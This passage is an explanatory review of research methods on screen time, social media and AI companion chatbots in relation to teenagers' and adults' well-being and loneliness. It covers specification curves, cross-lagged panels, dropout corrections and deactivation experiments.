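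Researchers can analyze even a short questionnaire in many ways. The Youth Risk Behavior Survey had five questions about sadness and suicide, and a researcher could use any one of them or average any combination, which gives 31 possible outcome measures. With three measures of technology use, two ways of scoring the answers, and a choice of whether to include control variables, there were 372 possible analyses. The Millennium Cohort Study had far more questions and allowed nearly 604 million analyses, of which Orben ran 20,004.

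The median estimates were −0.035 in the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, −0.005 in Monitoring the Future and −0.032 in the Millennium Cohort Study. An estimate of −0.035 means that teenagers whose technology use was one standard deviation higher had well-being 0.035 standard deviations lower. Chance does not explain these results, because none of the 500 artificial datasets for each survey had a median as large as the real one. But the association was very small, explaining at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

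Explaining 0.4% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, the square root of 0.004. If half of all teenagers were heavy users and half light users, a correlation of this size would mean that a randomly chosen light user had higher well-being than a randomly chosen heavy user about 54 times in 100.

To show how small this association was, Orben and Przybylski ran the same analysis on other things the surveys had asked about. In the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, the association between eating potatoes and well-being was 0.86 times as large as that for technology use. In the Millennium Cohort Study, the association for wearing glasses was 1.45 times as large. Journalists liked the potato comparison, but in the Millennium Cohort Study, technology use also had about as negative an association with well-being as binge drinking did, and a slightly more negative one than being arrested.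 Reporting only those two comparisons would have made the association seem alarming.

Ratios like these are also unstable because they divide by a number close to zero. Getting enough sleep had an association 1.65 times as large as that of technology use in the Millennium Cohort Study and 44 times as large in Monitoring the Future. Sleep had a stronger association in the American survey, but most of the difference is because technology use had almost no association there.

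The medians also hide large differences between specifications, as Orben's breakdown of the Millennium Cohort Study shows:

| Specifications included | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| All | −0.032 |
| Social media only | −0.056 |
| Weekday television only | −0.043 |
| Electronic games only | 0.013 |
| Well-being as teenagers reported it | −0.046 |
| Well-being as parents reported it | About 0 |
| Without control variables | −0.068 |
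| With control variables | −0.005 |

### The rerun for girls and social media

Twenge and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, thought that average hid the important result. With Jimmy Lozano and Kevin Cummins, they reran the specification curve analysis on the same three surveys and published the results in 2022. Haidt (2023) writes in *Social Media is a Major Cause of the Mental Illness Epidemic* that they first used Orben and Przybylski's choices and got exactly the same results. Then they changed four choices. They analyzed social media separately from television and other screens, and girls separately from boys. They dropped control variables that heavy use might have affected, and gave each well-being scale equal weight so that a scale with many parts could not dominate.

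Among girls, the median estimates for social media use now ranged from −0.11 to −0.24. Haidt summarises this as a correlation of roughly 0.20, or 4% of the variation, which is ten times Orben and Przybylski's maximum. He also compares social media use with binge drinking, marijuana use and lack of sleep, rather than with eating potatoes. Social media use was more strongly associated with poor mental health than the first two were, but less strongly than lack of sleep.

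Orben's breakdown helps explain the difference. Looking only at social media moves the median from −0.032 to −0.056 in the Millennium Cohort Study, and from −0.005 to −0.031 in Monitoring the Future. These are large proportional changes, but both medians are still far from −0.20. The control variables matter at least as much, since leaving them out of the Millennium Cohort analysis makes the median about 14 times as large. Orben and Przybylski did not report girls separately, so we cannot tell from their figures how much looking only at girls added.

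Twenge also objects to the weighting. Orben and Przybylski counted the parents' questionnaire eight times (as a total, five subscales and two combinations) but counted each of the teenagers' three questionnaires once, so Twenge concludes that parents supplied 73% of the data. That is true of the ready-made questionnaires, but Orben and Przybylski also used single questions and hundreds of random combinations of them. Across the whole Millennium Cohort analysis, parents supplied 834 of the 1,667 well-being measures, almost exactly half, which is still enough to pull the median towards zero.

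The results also depend on whether parents or teenagers answer the questions. Semken and Rossell (2022), in *Specification analysis for technology use and teenager well-being*, reanalysed two of the three surveys with a different statistical method. Compared with teenagers who used no social media, those who used it for seven or more hours a day had 2.72 times the odds of reporting depressive symptoms, but only about half the odds of being rated by their parents as having serious difficulties. Twenge thinks the parents did not know how much their children were suffering. Orben suggests instead that part of the link may arise because the same teenager answers the questions about both social media use and well-being. A teenager in a gloomy mood might give gloomy answers about everything, including time wasted online. Parents' ratings avoid this problem, but parents cannot see everything. The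 surveys do not show which explanation is right, and both may be.

### Why averaging does not remove confounding

Running 20,000 specifications does not protect against confounders. Semken and Rossell showed this with simulated data containing one confounder and a supposed cause that had no effect. Of the two specifications, the one that controlled for the confounder correctly gave an estimate near 0, and the one that left it out gave an estimate near 1, so the median was about 0.5. The specification curve test indicated a real effect in all 100 simulations.

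In a survey about chatbots, specifications that ignore shyness could be wrong in the same way, and averaging them with the others would make the result partly wrong. Surveying more people would only make the wrong answer more precise. Semken and Rossell's alternative gives more weight to the specifications that fit the data best, but they acknowledge that it cannot correct for an unmeasured confounder and that their own results do not show cause.

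Adding every available control variable can also distort the result. Twenge, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being*, made this objection to a companion paper by Orben and Przybylski, which used time diaries as well as questionnaires. That paper controlled for closeness to parents, time spent with parents and parents' distress. Suppose a girl spends every evening on Instagram, drifts away from her parents and becomes unhappy as a result. Drifting apart is a mediator, meaning it is part of how the harm happened. An analysis that compares her only with girls who are equally distant from their parents will miss that harm.

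Parents' distress raises a different problem, because both heavy screen use and the child's unhappiness may cause it. Statisticians call such a variable a collider. If a child with distressed parents hardly uses screens, something else must be upsetting the parents, and the child's unhappiness is a likely cause. Light users in this group will therefore tend to be unhappy, so comparing children within the group makes heavy use look less harmful than it is.

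But closeness to parents could equally be a confounder. A girl who already gets on badly with her parents may be unhappy for that reason and also spend more time on her phone to avoid them. In that case, leaving out the control would exaggerate the harm. A survey that asks everything at once cannot show which came first. The median with controls (−0.005) may therefore understate the harm and the median without them (−0.068) may overstate it, and there is no particular reason to favor the midpoint.

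### Whether a small effect matters

Sceptics and alarmists often describe the same result with different statistics. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teenagers, 200 are heavy users of social media, and 32 of them (16%) are depressed, compared with 64 of the other 800 (8%). Heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed, but the correlation between heavy use and depression is only about 0.11, or roughly 1% of the variation, which makes the same difference sound trivial. Twenge notes that psychologists tend to report correlations while medical researchers compare rates, so the two fields can reach opposite conclusions from similar data.

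Small effects can matter because so many people are exposed. If heavy use caused the whole difference in this example, it would account for 16 of the 96 depressed teenagers, or 16,000 in a population of a million. But if another factor caused the difference, cutting use would help none of them. Weak correlations are particularly open to this doubt. A single unmeasured trait that correlated at 0.25 with both technology use and well-being would produce a correlation of 0.06 between them. To produce 0.20, it would need a correlation of about 0.45 with each. Twenge and Haidt's larger estimate is therefore harder to attribute to confounding, though several weaker confounders together could still produce it. The critic Aaron Brown distrusts any field where the odds ratios are below 3. Haidt answers him at length in *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*. Brown's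 standard seems too strict, since it would dismiss many real but moderate harms.

Twenge also argues that small effects can build up over time. A loss of 0.02 SD a year would reach 0.1 SD in five years if nothing reversed it. But a survey of teenagers who have used social media for years should already include much of that build-up, so adding more would partly count it twice. This objection is weaker for chatbots, because few teenagers have used them heavily for long.

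An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If heavy chatbot use lowered social skill by one SD in one teenager in twenty and did nothing to the rest, the average loss would be only 0.05 SD. Haidt describes a hypothetical in which girls who become addicted to Instagram in early puberty suffer lasting harm, while everyone else is fine. A survey of older teenagers might then show only a weak correlation. Benefits to some people can also offset harm to others in the average. But a small average is equally compatible with hardly anyone being affected. Researchers who suspect that a particular group is vulnerable should name it before looking at the data, because a search through enough subgroups will nearly always turn up one that seems to be harmed.

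Both sides read too much into comparisons with other influences. Haidt and Twenge point out that childhood lead exposure has a correlation of only about −0.11 with adult IQ, and few people would call lead harmless. This shows that a weak correlation can reflect a serious harm, but not that any particular weak correlation does. Researchers worry about lead because they have other evidence that it damages the brain. Nobody has comparable evidence that potatoes are harmful, and the correlation with potatoes may be due to confounding.

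### What errors in reported screen time do

Most of these surveys asked teenagers how many hours they spent on a screen, which is hard to estimate. Haidt illustrates the difficulty by asking readers to estimate their own daily time on email and texting. If the errors are random, they make the measured correlation weaker than the true one. For example, if the true correlation between social media use and well-being is −0.20, and reported hours have a correlation of 0.5 with real hours, the survey will show a correlation of about −0.10, and the share of variation explained will fall from 4% to 1%. Orben accepts that such errors may have made the 2019 estimates too small.

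Some errors are systematic, though. If unhappy teenagers feel guilty about their phones and overestimate their hours, the survey will show a link even if screens have no effect. If the heaviest users understate their hours to avoid criticism, the link may look weaker or stronger, depending on who understates and by how much. Control variables can also be measured badly. Adjusting for a poor measure of shyness removes only part of the confounding, so a false link can remain even after the researcher has controlled for the right trait.

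Researchers also disagree about how inaccurate the self-reports are. In their time-diary paper, Orben and Przybylski found a correlation of only 0.18 between questionnaire answers and diaries in an Irish study, and concluded that the questionnaires were of little use. Twenge, Blake and colleagues replied that the questionnaires and diaries did not cover the same activities. When they compared self-reports of weekday gaming with diary entries for gaming, they found a correlation of 0.33. That is still low, but the diary covered one particular weekday and the question was about a typical one, so the two would not have matched perfectly even if everyone had answered honestly and remembered accurately.

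Hours of use may also be the wrong thing to measure. Twenge, Blake and colleagues note that light users often have higher well-being than both heavy users and people who don't use the technology at all. A straight line fits this pattern badly and may show almost no association. Their reply also includes a result much more relevant to social skill than most of this debate. Low prosocial behaviour (little kindness and helpfulness towards others) was nearly twice as common among heavy gamers (28.7%) as among light gamers (14.5%). But boys tend to play more and to get lower ratings for kindness, which could explain at least some of the gap.

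### Where the dispute stands

By 2023 the two sides disagreed less about the size of the correlation than their headlines suggested. Haidt pointed out that Orben's own 2020 review of earlier reviews put the correlation between social media use and well-being between −0.10 and −0.15 for boys and girls combined. A meta-analysis of 226 studies, led by Jeff Hancock of Stanford University, found correlations of 0.12 with depression and 0.13 with anxiety, but none with a combined measure of well-being. Because the correlations are usually stronger among girls, Haidt argued that everyone should accept a figure above 0.15 for them. That seems fair for depression and anxiety, but the figure does not show what causes the correlation.

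The main disagreement is now about whether social media causes poor mental health. Sewall and Parry (2024), in *Social media and youth mental health*, used simulations and specification curves to show how models that omit confounders can exaggerate the harm of social media. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, from After Babel, describes a 2024 debate between Haidt and the developmental psychologist Candice Odgers, and reviews six studies that followed teenagers to see whether social media use predicts later depression.

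In the most sceptical recent account, *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) examined 25 influential reviews and concluded that the associations vary widely and come mostly from surveys taken at a single point in time. Two of the reviews found that better studies gave smaller or more consistent effects. Mansfield and colleagues also cite a US National Academies report, which concluded that published research does not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population. Przybylski co-wrote the paper, so it is not a neutral verdict on the dispute. But its point about study quality is a serious problem for Haidt's argument, because a real effect should usually become clearer as measurements improve.

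Some of the disagreement is about how much evidence is needed to justify restrictions, which people can dispute even when they agree on the correlations. Haidt thinks parents and lawmakers should act if social media is more likely than not to be harmful, since keeping a ten-year-old off Instagram has little downside. Mansfield and colleagues reply that bans based on weak evidence can also do harm, and criticise Australia's decision in November 2024 to ban social media accounts for under-16s.

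Another reanalysis of these three datasets would not settle the question of cause, because each analysis uses answers from a single point in time. Better evidence has to come from other kinds of study, such as experiments in which people deactivate their social media accounts.

### What this means for surveys about AI

A survey that asks teenagers how often they "use AI" would repeat the mistake of treating television and Instagram as one thing. Researchers should ask separately about homework help and nightly conversations with a Replika companion, and analyze girls and boys separately if they expect the sexes to differ. They should also report self-ratings, parents' ratings and tests of social skill separately, because teenagers' and parents' reports in the Millennium Cohort Study gave such different results.

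The choice of controls should depend on how chatbots are thought to cause harm. If the worry is that they displace friends, a researcher should not adjust for time spent with friends during the period of chatbot use, because that would remove the effect being studied. Adjusting for time with friends before the teenager started using chatbots would make sense. Shyness measured beforehand is also a good control, but shyness measured later is doubtful because heavy chatbot use might have made the teenager shyer.

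Mansfield and colleagues think self-reported time could be an even worse measure for AI than for social media, because developers are building AI into many other products. A teenager may not count an AI reply inside a messaging app as talking to AI. But companies usually store chatbot conversations, so with users' permission, researchers could measure how long people talked and whether they talked about algebra or a quarrel with a friend.

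Researchers should also publish their list of specifications before they see the results, so that a specification curve can show whether a finding depends on one convenient choice. The same applies to experiments. The reported findings of a trial by MIT and OpenAI, for example, changed between versions of the paper. But all 120 specifications could still be wrong in the same direction if lonely teenagers are more likely to seek out AI companions and nobody measured their loneliness beforehand.

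## Surveys that follow AI companion users over time

Researchers need to know how lonely people were before they used chatbots to tell whether the chatbots made them lonely or they were lonely already. Panel studies can record this because they survey the same people two or more times. Several panels now follow people who talk to AI for company or support.

One-off surveys of AI companion users have had mixed results. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company tended to be less lonely, but the most emotionally dependent users were lonelier. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese survey in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, especially among lonely people. By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions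 May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few human ties who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness.

These users differ in age, country and product, so all four findings could be right.

### How a cross-lagged analysis works

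Suppose researchers ask 1,000 adults in January and again in May how lonely they feel and how often they talk to chatbots for company. A cross-lagged analysis fits two equations, with every score in standard deviations:

- May loneliness = a × January loneliness + b × January chatbot use
- May chatbot use = c × January chatbot use + d × January loneliness

The numbers a and c measure how much people stay the same. The number b is used to test for harm, by measuring whether heavier chatbot users were lonelier in May than lighter users who had been equally lonely in January. The number d is used to test for reverse causation, by measuring whether, among people who at first used chatbots equally, the lonelier ones later used them more. Both b and d can be above zero, in which case loneliness and chatbot use may increase each other.

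Putting the supposed cause before the effect is a real improvement on a single survey, but stable differences between people can still produce a false result. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on loneliness and loneliness has no effect on chatbot use. Some people are simply a bit lonelier than others year after year, and the same people are a bit fonder of chatbots. Use and loneliness then correlate at, say, 0.2, whether researchers measure them in the same month or four months apart. Each also correlates at 0.6 with itself four months later. The analysis will give

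b = (0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.08

and the same figure for d. A researcher would report that chatbots make people lonelier and that loneliness drives people to chatbots, when neither is true. This happens because one January score is an imperfect guide to how lonely someone usually is. Chatbot use carries some extra information about that, so it helps to predict May loneliness without causing any of it.

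A newer version, the random-intercept cross-lagged model, is designed to remove these stable differences. *Adolescents' offline meetings with online contacts* explains that it splits each score into the person's typical level and their departure from that level at each survey. Researchers can then test whether someone who uses chatbots more than usual becomes lonelier than usual by the next survey. This requires at least three waves. Many panel studies still use the older version, and *Within-person reciprocal associations among physical activity, loneliness, and social anxiety in adolescence* argues that this makes it unclear whether their results reflect change within a person at all.

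The newer model does not control for confounders that change over time. If a woman loses her job in February, she may talk to ChatGPT more that spring and be lonelier by summer, and researchers cannot tell why by comparing her with her own typical levels.

### Two measures of loneliness, two headlines

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reports on the largest of these panels, which surveyed adults in four countries four times over a year. The panel had 2,149 participants with an average age of 40, half of them in the UK and the rest in the US, Canada and Australia, according to *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026).

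Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months. These included companionship and regular social conversation, but also advice on life decisions, so someone who had asked Claude whether to change jobs could count. In each wave, 26% to 30% of respondents had used a chatbot in at least one of these ways.

Folk and Dunn measured loneliness in two ways. One was a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt from others. The other was a broader measure of social connection, which tends to change less over time. The results differed:

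| Did one predict the other four months later? | Emotional isolation (one question) | Social connection (broader measure) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling worse, then more chatbot use | Yes | Yes |
| More chatbot use, then feeling worse | Yes | No significant effect |

Read alone, the first column could suggest that chatbots make lonely people lonelier. The second column supports a less striking conclusion, that people who feel disconnected use chatbots more. Both results come from the same people in the same year, and a specification curve would have had to include both.

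In Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that nobody should expect chatbot use to "reshape our whole self-image", and that subtle changes ought to appear first in people's feelings of isolation. That is plausible, but there are also statistical explanations. A single question is usually a noisier measure than a scale, so adjusting for earlier loneliness may have removed only part of its influence, which is how the false 0.08 arose above. The two effects may also be the same size. If one estimate were 0.06 and the other 0.04, each with a standard error of 0.025, only the first would be statistically significant, though the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

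Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, such as moving house, a breakup or becoming a parent, which might have explained both loneliness and chatbot use. Breakups tended to come before a fall in social connection but not before a rise in chatbot use, so they probably do not explain the link. A friendship that slowly cools could still explain it, but questions about major life events would not capture such a gradual change.

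The finding that loneliness comes before chatbot use is the firmest because it appeared on both measures. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* describes an earlier study that found a similar pattern. Mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later problems. It is less certain that chatbot use increases loneliness, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

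*The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* found the opposite for an older technology. It followed 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 and over through four waves between 2011 and 2022, and used the random-intercept model. Using the internet socially predicted slightly lower loneliness at the next wave (−0.07), and loneliness did not predict later internet use. Older people who use the internet socially are usually talking to another person, but that difference from AI companions is at best an incomplete explanation, because the study found no evidence that more frequent contact with people accounted for the benefit. The participants were also much older than Folk and Dunn's, and the waves were about three years apart.

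### Character.AI users a year later

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied people who are much more likely to be heavy users. They recruited 1,182 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month and had talked to at least three of its characters. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey.

Zhang and colleagues measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to confide in them. The intensity scale includes time per day and items such as whether people would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available, so it partly measures attachment. They measured well-being as the average of answers to six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

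Engagement tended to persist. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were also more likely to use them for companionship (0.32) and to confide in them (0.28) a year later, even after accounting for how much they did so at first. If people drift into companionship this way, a survey that sorts them by why they first signed up will misclassify some of them. The stable differences described earlier could also produce part of this pattern, because two waves are too few to separate a person's typical level from a change in that level.

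The paper's main claim is about displacement, which Zhang and colleagues test as a path with two steps. People whose chatbot use was one SD more intense spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person. People who spent one SD more time with others had well-being about 0.14 SD higher, after allowing for their chatbot use and their well-being a year earlier. Multiplying the two steps gives the effect that runs through in-person time:

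−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

Confiding in chatbots and using them for companionship gave almost the same tiny figure. Based on the spread of answers to the six questions, 0.02 SD is about 0.03 points on the seven-point scale. A very intense user, two SD above average, would lose about 0.07 points this way.

Lower in-person interaction accounts for roughly 30% of the link between chatbot use and well-being, although the abstract says it "mainly explained" the link. Intensity of use had a total association of about −0.08 with well-being at the second survey. About −0.02 of that was explained by in-person time, and −0.06 was not. The −0.06 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), which may be why it gets so little weight in the paper, but it is still the larger part of the association.

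### What a year between surveys did not settle

The larger problem is that Zhang and colleagues took all three quantities in the displacement path (chatbot engagement, in-person time and final well-being) from the second survey. Although the surveys were a year apart, these data can't show which change came first. A man who is already unhappy may stop seeing his friends and talk to his Character.AI companion instead. He would produce the same correlations as a man who became unhappy because time with his companion replaced time with friends.

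The first survey did not measure in-person time either, so it is unclear whether heavy users had cut back on seeing people or had never seen many. The first step of the analysis adjusts for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the platform, and corrects for dropout, but it does not directly adjust for how happy people were at the start. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial by some of the same researchers, provides better evidence that AI use reduces contact.

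The results that span the year are less alarming. Engagement at the first survey had no significant direct link to well-being at the second. For intensity, the estimate was −0.03 (p = 0.51), after adjusting for starting well-being and later engagement. The paper's "longitudinal pathway" is again two estimates multiplied together. Early intensity predicted later intensity (0.42), and later intensity was associated with lower well-being (−0.08), giving a product of −0.03. The first estimate shows that heavy users tend to remain heavy users, but the second comes from a single survey and doesn't track change over time.

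Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by simulating how much people might have used chatbots between the surveys. They blended each person's two answers in different proportions and reran the models. The link with well-being was negative in every blend, but it was weaker when the earlier answer counted for more. This pattern would appear if recent use does the harm, but also if unhappy people currently use chatbots more. The simulation can't distinguish between these explanations because it adds no new information about what anyone did between the surveys.

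Zhang and colleagues identified companionship use in more than one way. When they used people's own descriptions of their relationship with chatbots, its association with well-being at the second survey was −0.06 and significant (p = 0.04). When they used answers to questions about purpose, it was −0.06 and not significant (p = 0.10). The two estimates are the same to two decimal places, so the difference in significance is little reason to treat the results as conflicting. All the measures gave a small negative association, but none of them shows what causes it.

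### Who dropped out

Of the 1,182 people in the first Character.AI survey, 63% did not complete the second. Zhang and colleagues had recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and much of the dropout occurred because about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on the site.

Dropout was not random. The people less likely to return for the second survey were those who had used chatbots intensively at the start, those with higher well-being, men, and people in relationships. This alone can make a comparison of averages misleading. Character.AI users' agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" averaged 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. This does not necessarily mean that users became less satisfied over the year, because the second average leaves out many of the people who had been happiest at the start.

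To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues used a method named after the economist James Heckman:

1. They estimated each person's chance of returning from their first-survey answers and the number of earlier Prolific tasks on their record.
2. They turned that chance into a correction term, which is larger for people who looked unlikely to return.
3. They added the term to the models of engagement, in-person time and well-being, so that returners who resembled the dropouts could show how the dropouts might have differed.

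The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Here that variable is the number of Prolific tasks a person had completed, which was by far the strongest predictor of returning. It is probably related to the outcome in other ways, though, since somebody who completes thousands of online tasks may well spend more time at home alone than somebody who tried a few and lost interest. The results suggest this too, because people who returned despite seeming unlikely to reported more time with others. The dropouts may therefore have had fuller social lives than the people who stayed.

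No correction can recover what happened to people after they left the panel. The panel would lose evidence against harm if some heavy users made new friends, became happier and no longer had time for paid surveys, and it would lose evidence of harm if others became too depressed to answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove bias from factors they did not observe.

Folk and Dunn's panel kept more of its members, but only 979 of the 2,149 (46%) completed all four surveys. Most of their participants were not heavy users, so there were fewer heavy users who could drop out.

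### Feeling supported by AI and anxious around people

A third panel study comes closer to measuring social skill. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges three times in one term, about eight weeks apart. On average, the students were 19 and used AI chat tools for 38.5 minutes a day.

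Hu mainly measured how supported students felt by AI, and did not test whether heavy use predicted anything. Hu reworded a questionnaire about support from people online to refer to AI, with items such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for." A student who used AI for ten minutes a day could score highly. The outcomes were loneliness and social interaction anxiety, which includes tension with unfamiliar people and difficulty making eye contact.

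Students who felt more supported by AI were more anxious around people eight weeks later. A one-SD difference in support predicted 0.16 SD more anxiety, or about two points on an 80-point scale, in both intervals between surveys. Feeling supported also predicted less loneliness (−0.17), but only in the second interval. This link appeared mainly among students who already had good support from family and friends, and it was not significant among those with little.

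The same experience was associated with less loneliness but more social anxiety, so a single number would not summarize the effect of chatbots. Hu suggests that AI conversation may offer no practice at negotiating conflict or repairing a relationship, but also that socially anxious students may prefer it. The second explanation remains a serious possibility because Hu's main results leave out the path from anxiety to later AI support, and the random-intercept model, which might have separated lasting shyness from change, did not produce a stable solution. In the simple example above, raising the underlying correlation from 0.2 to 0.35 creates a false coefficient of 0.16.

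Hu recruited whole classes but had no record of which class each student was in, so the analysis treats classmates as unrelated and probably makes its estimates look more precise than they are. The depression figures are also hard to reconcile. The share of students above a screening threshold for depression rises from 55% in the second wave to 73% in the third, while the average score hardly changes (12.39 and 12.45) and the spread of scores stays about the same. These figures matter because the model controls for depression.

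This study was not designed to measure social skill. Anxiety could erode students' social skills if it made them avoid people for long enough, but Hu did not measure avoidance or time spent with others.

### No tests of empathy or social competence

The panels described here measured how people felt, how much company they had, or what they thought of their chatbot. None scored anyone's empathy or social competence. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the panels that measured opinions of the chatbot, had 110 companion users chat with an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their views of the generic chatbot moved closer to their views of their own companions.

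| Panel | People | Length | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 adults in four countries | 12 months, four waves | Emotional isolation, social connection |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 adult Character.AI users, 439 at the end | About 12 months, two waves | Well-being (including loneliness), in-person time |
| Hu | 1,200 vocational students in China | About 16 weeks, three waves | Loneliness, social interaction anxiety |
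| Hwang and colleagues | 110 adult companion users | Four weekly chats | Perceptions of a chatbot and attachment to it |

The studies usually cited for or against harm don't include a panel study that tested AI users' empathy, though one may exist. At least one experiment, the three-week trial in Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), included social competence among its measures.

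These panels also leave out children. Hu's students were 17 to 24, and the Character.AI users were all adults.

The closest thing to evidence about younger people's social skills is what they say about themselves. In *The adaptive ecological trap*, an interview study of adolescents' dependence on AI, several participants felt that AI's formulaic sympathy had made them less sensitive to complicated emotions. One tenth-grade boy contrasted a chatbot that soothes any bad feeling at once with a quarrel with a good friend. These accounts are a good reason to test the idea, but people are poor judges of their own empathy, and a study of dependence is likely to attract teenagers who already think something has gone wrong.

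Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes an article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* by the psychologist Thao Ha and colleagues. They argue that teenagers who take their relationship problems to AI may miss chances to learn from people. The article draws on existing surveys and on conversations with teenagers, and does not measure anyone's skills, so it does not fill the gap, despite the university's headline.

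Ha is now recruiting for a more useful study, which will follow 300 adolescents and their romantic partners for 18 months and collect data from the teenagers' phones. The phone data should show when they used AI, so the researchers won't have to rely on the teenagers' memory. Because both partners take part, the researchers could also ask each one how the other handles an argument, which no panel study of AI users described here has done.

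## Social media experiments: what happens when people stop using it

Panel studies leave doubt about cause because people choose how much they use a technology. In a deactivation experiment, researchers avoid this problem by randomly picking some of a platform's users and paying or asking them to stop for a while. The others carry on as usual or stop for a shorter time.

Most of these experiments measured mood or mental health, not social skill. They matter here because a researcher who paid people to give up Replika would face the same problems.

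### Two experiments before US elections

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomised 2,897 Facebook users and had some of them deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated reported higher well-being, by about 0.09 SD in the data used by a later meta-analysis. They also knew less about the news, held less polarised political views, and used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

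Two of the same researchers, Allcott and Gentzkow, then helped run a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks. The rest could earn $25 by staying off for only the first week, so the experiment tested the effect of five extra weeks. Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in the research but could not block the results.

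Before and after, participants said how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The researchers combined the three answers into one index:

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the index | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Where the median user would end up | 52.4th percentile | 51.6th percentile |
| Share of the average effect of psychological treatments (0.27 SD) | 22% | 15% |

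Not everyone who was paid to stay away did so, and these figures are adjusted to describe the people who actually stopped. On a typical day, 15–20% of the paid group still used the platform, compared with about 90% of the others. The researchers in effect divided the difference between the groups by the share of normal use that the payment eliminated. For Facebook that share was 0.87, so a raw difference of about 0.052 SD becomes 0.060.

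The Instagram result is less certain than the Facebook one. It is significant on its own (p = 0.016), but not after the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes, most of them political. The largest Instagram effect, 0.111 SD, was among women aged 18 to 24, which fits Haidt's worry about Instagram and young women. But the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the Facebook effect was larger among people over 35 than among younger users.

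The participants were also an unusual group. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and about one in 530 ended up in the main analysis. The researchers weighted the results to resemble Facebook's users on characteristics such as politics and education, but people who already wanted to quit may still be overrepresented.

Allcott and colleagues also analysed their participants as if there had been no experiment, first by comparing heavier with lighter users and then by following the same people over time. The estimates from both methods differed unpredictably from the experimental ones, and some had the wrong sign. This bears directly on surveys about AI, because panel studies of Character.AI users rely on much the same methods.

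### What people did with the time

In the 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook reported spending more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. If their reports are accurate, Facebook had been displacing some of their time with people.

The 2020 experiment gives less support for displacement. Between 25% and 30% of participants let the researchers track their app use on their phones. Leaving Facebook cut their time on it by 37 minutes a day but reduced total app use by only 9 minutes, because they spent most of the freed time on other apps. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes a day but did not detectably reduce total app use. The logs are probably more reliable than people's memories of how they spent a month, but they cover only phones and don't show whether anyone spent those 9 minutes with a friend.

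The 2020 experiment mostly compared using Facebook or Instagram with doing other things on a phone, so it gives little evidence of what would happen if people replaced Instagram with time with other people. An experiment on chatbots could have the same problem, because people who give up Character.AI might move to ChatGPT or TikTok. The researchers would need to track this to know what they had tested.

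### Ferguson's average

By 2024 there were dozens of smaller experiments, and the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined the results of 27 of them in a meta-analysis. The average benefit of using less social media was 0.088 standard deviations, and the confidence interval (the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data) just included zero. Ferguson concluded that the experiments undermined claims by Haidt and Twenge that cutting back would improve teenagers' mental health.

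Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied in After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* (2024). They objected that Ferguson had combined experiments with little in common. In some, people gave up social media for weeks, while in others they looked at their own Facebook page for ten minutes in a laboratory. Ferguson had also averaged together the results for loneliness, depression and life satisfaction.

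Haidt and Rausch kept Ferguson's numbers but sorted the studies by length. In the ten experiments that lasted at least two weeks, people who stopped using social media benefited by an average of 0.20 SD. In the four that lasted less than a week, people who stopped felt worse, by 0.17 SD. Haidt and Rausch attributed this to withdrawal, which they said peaks after a few days and often lasts up to two weeks. On this view, averaging short and long breaks together hides the benefit of the longer ones.

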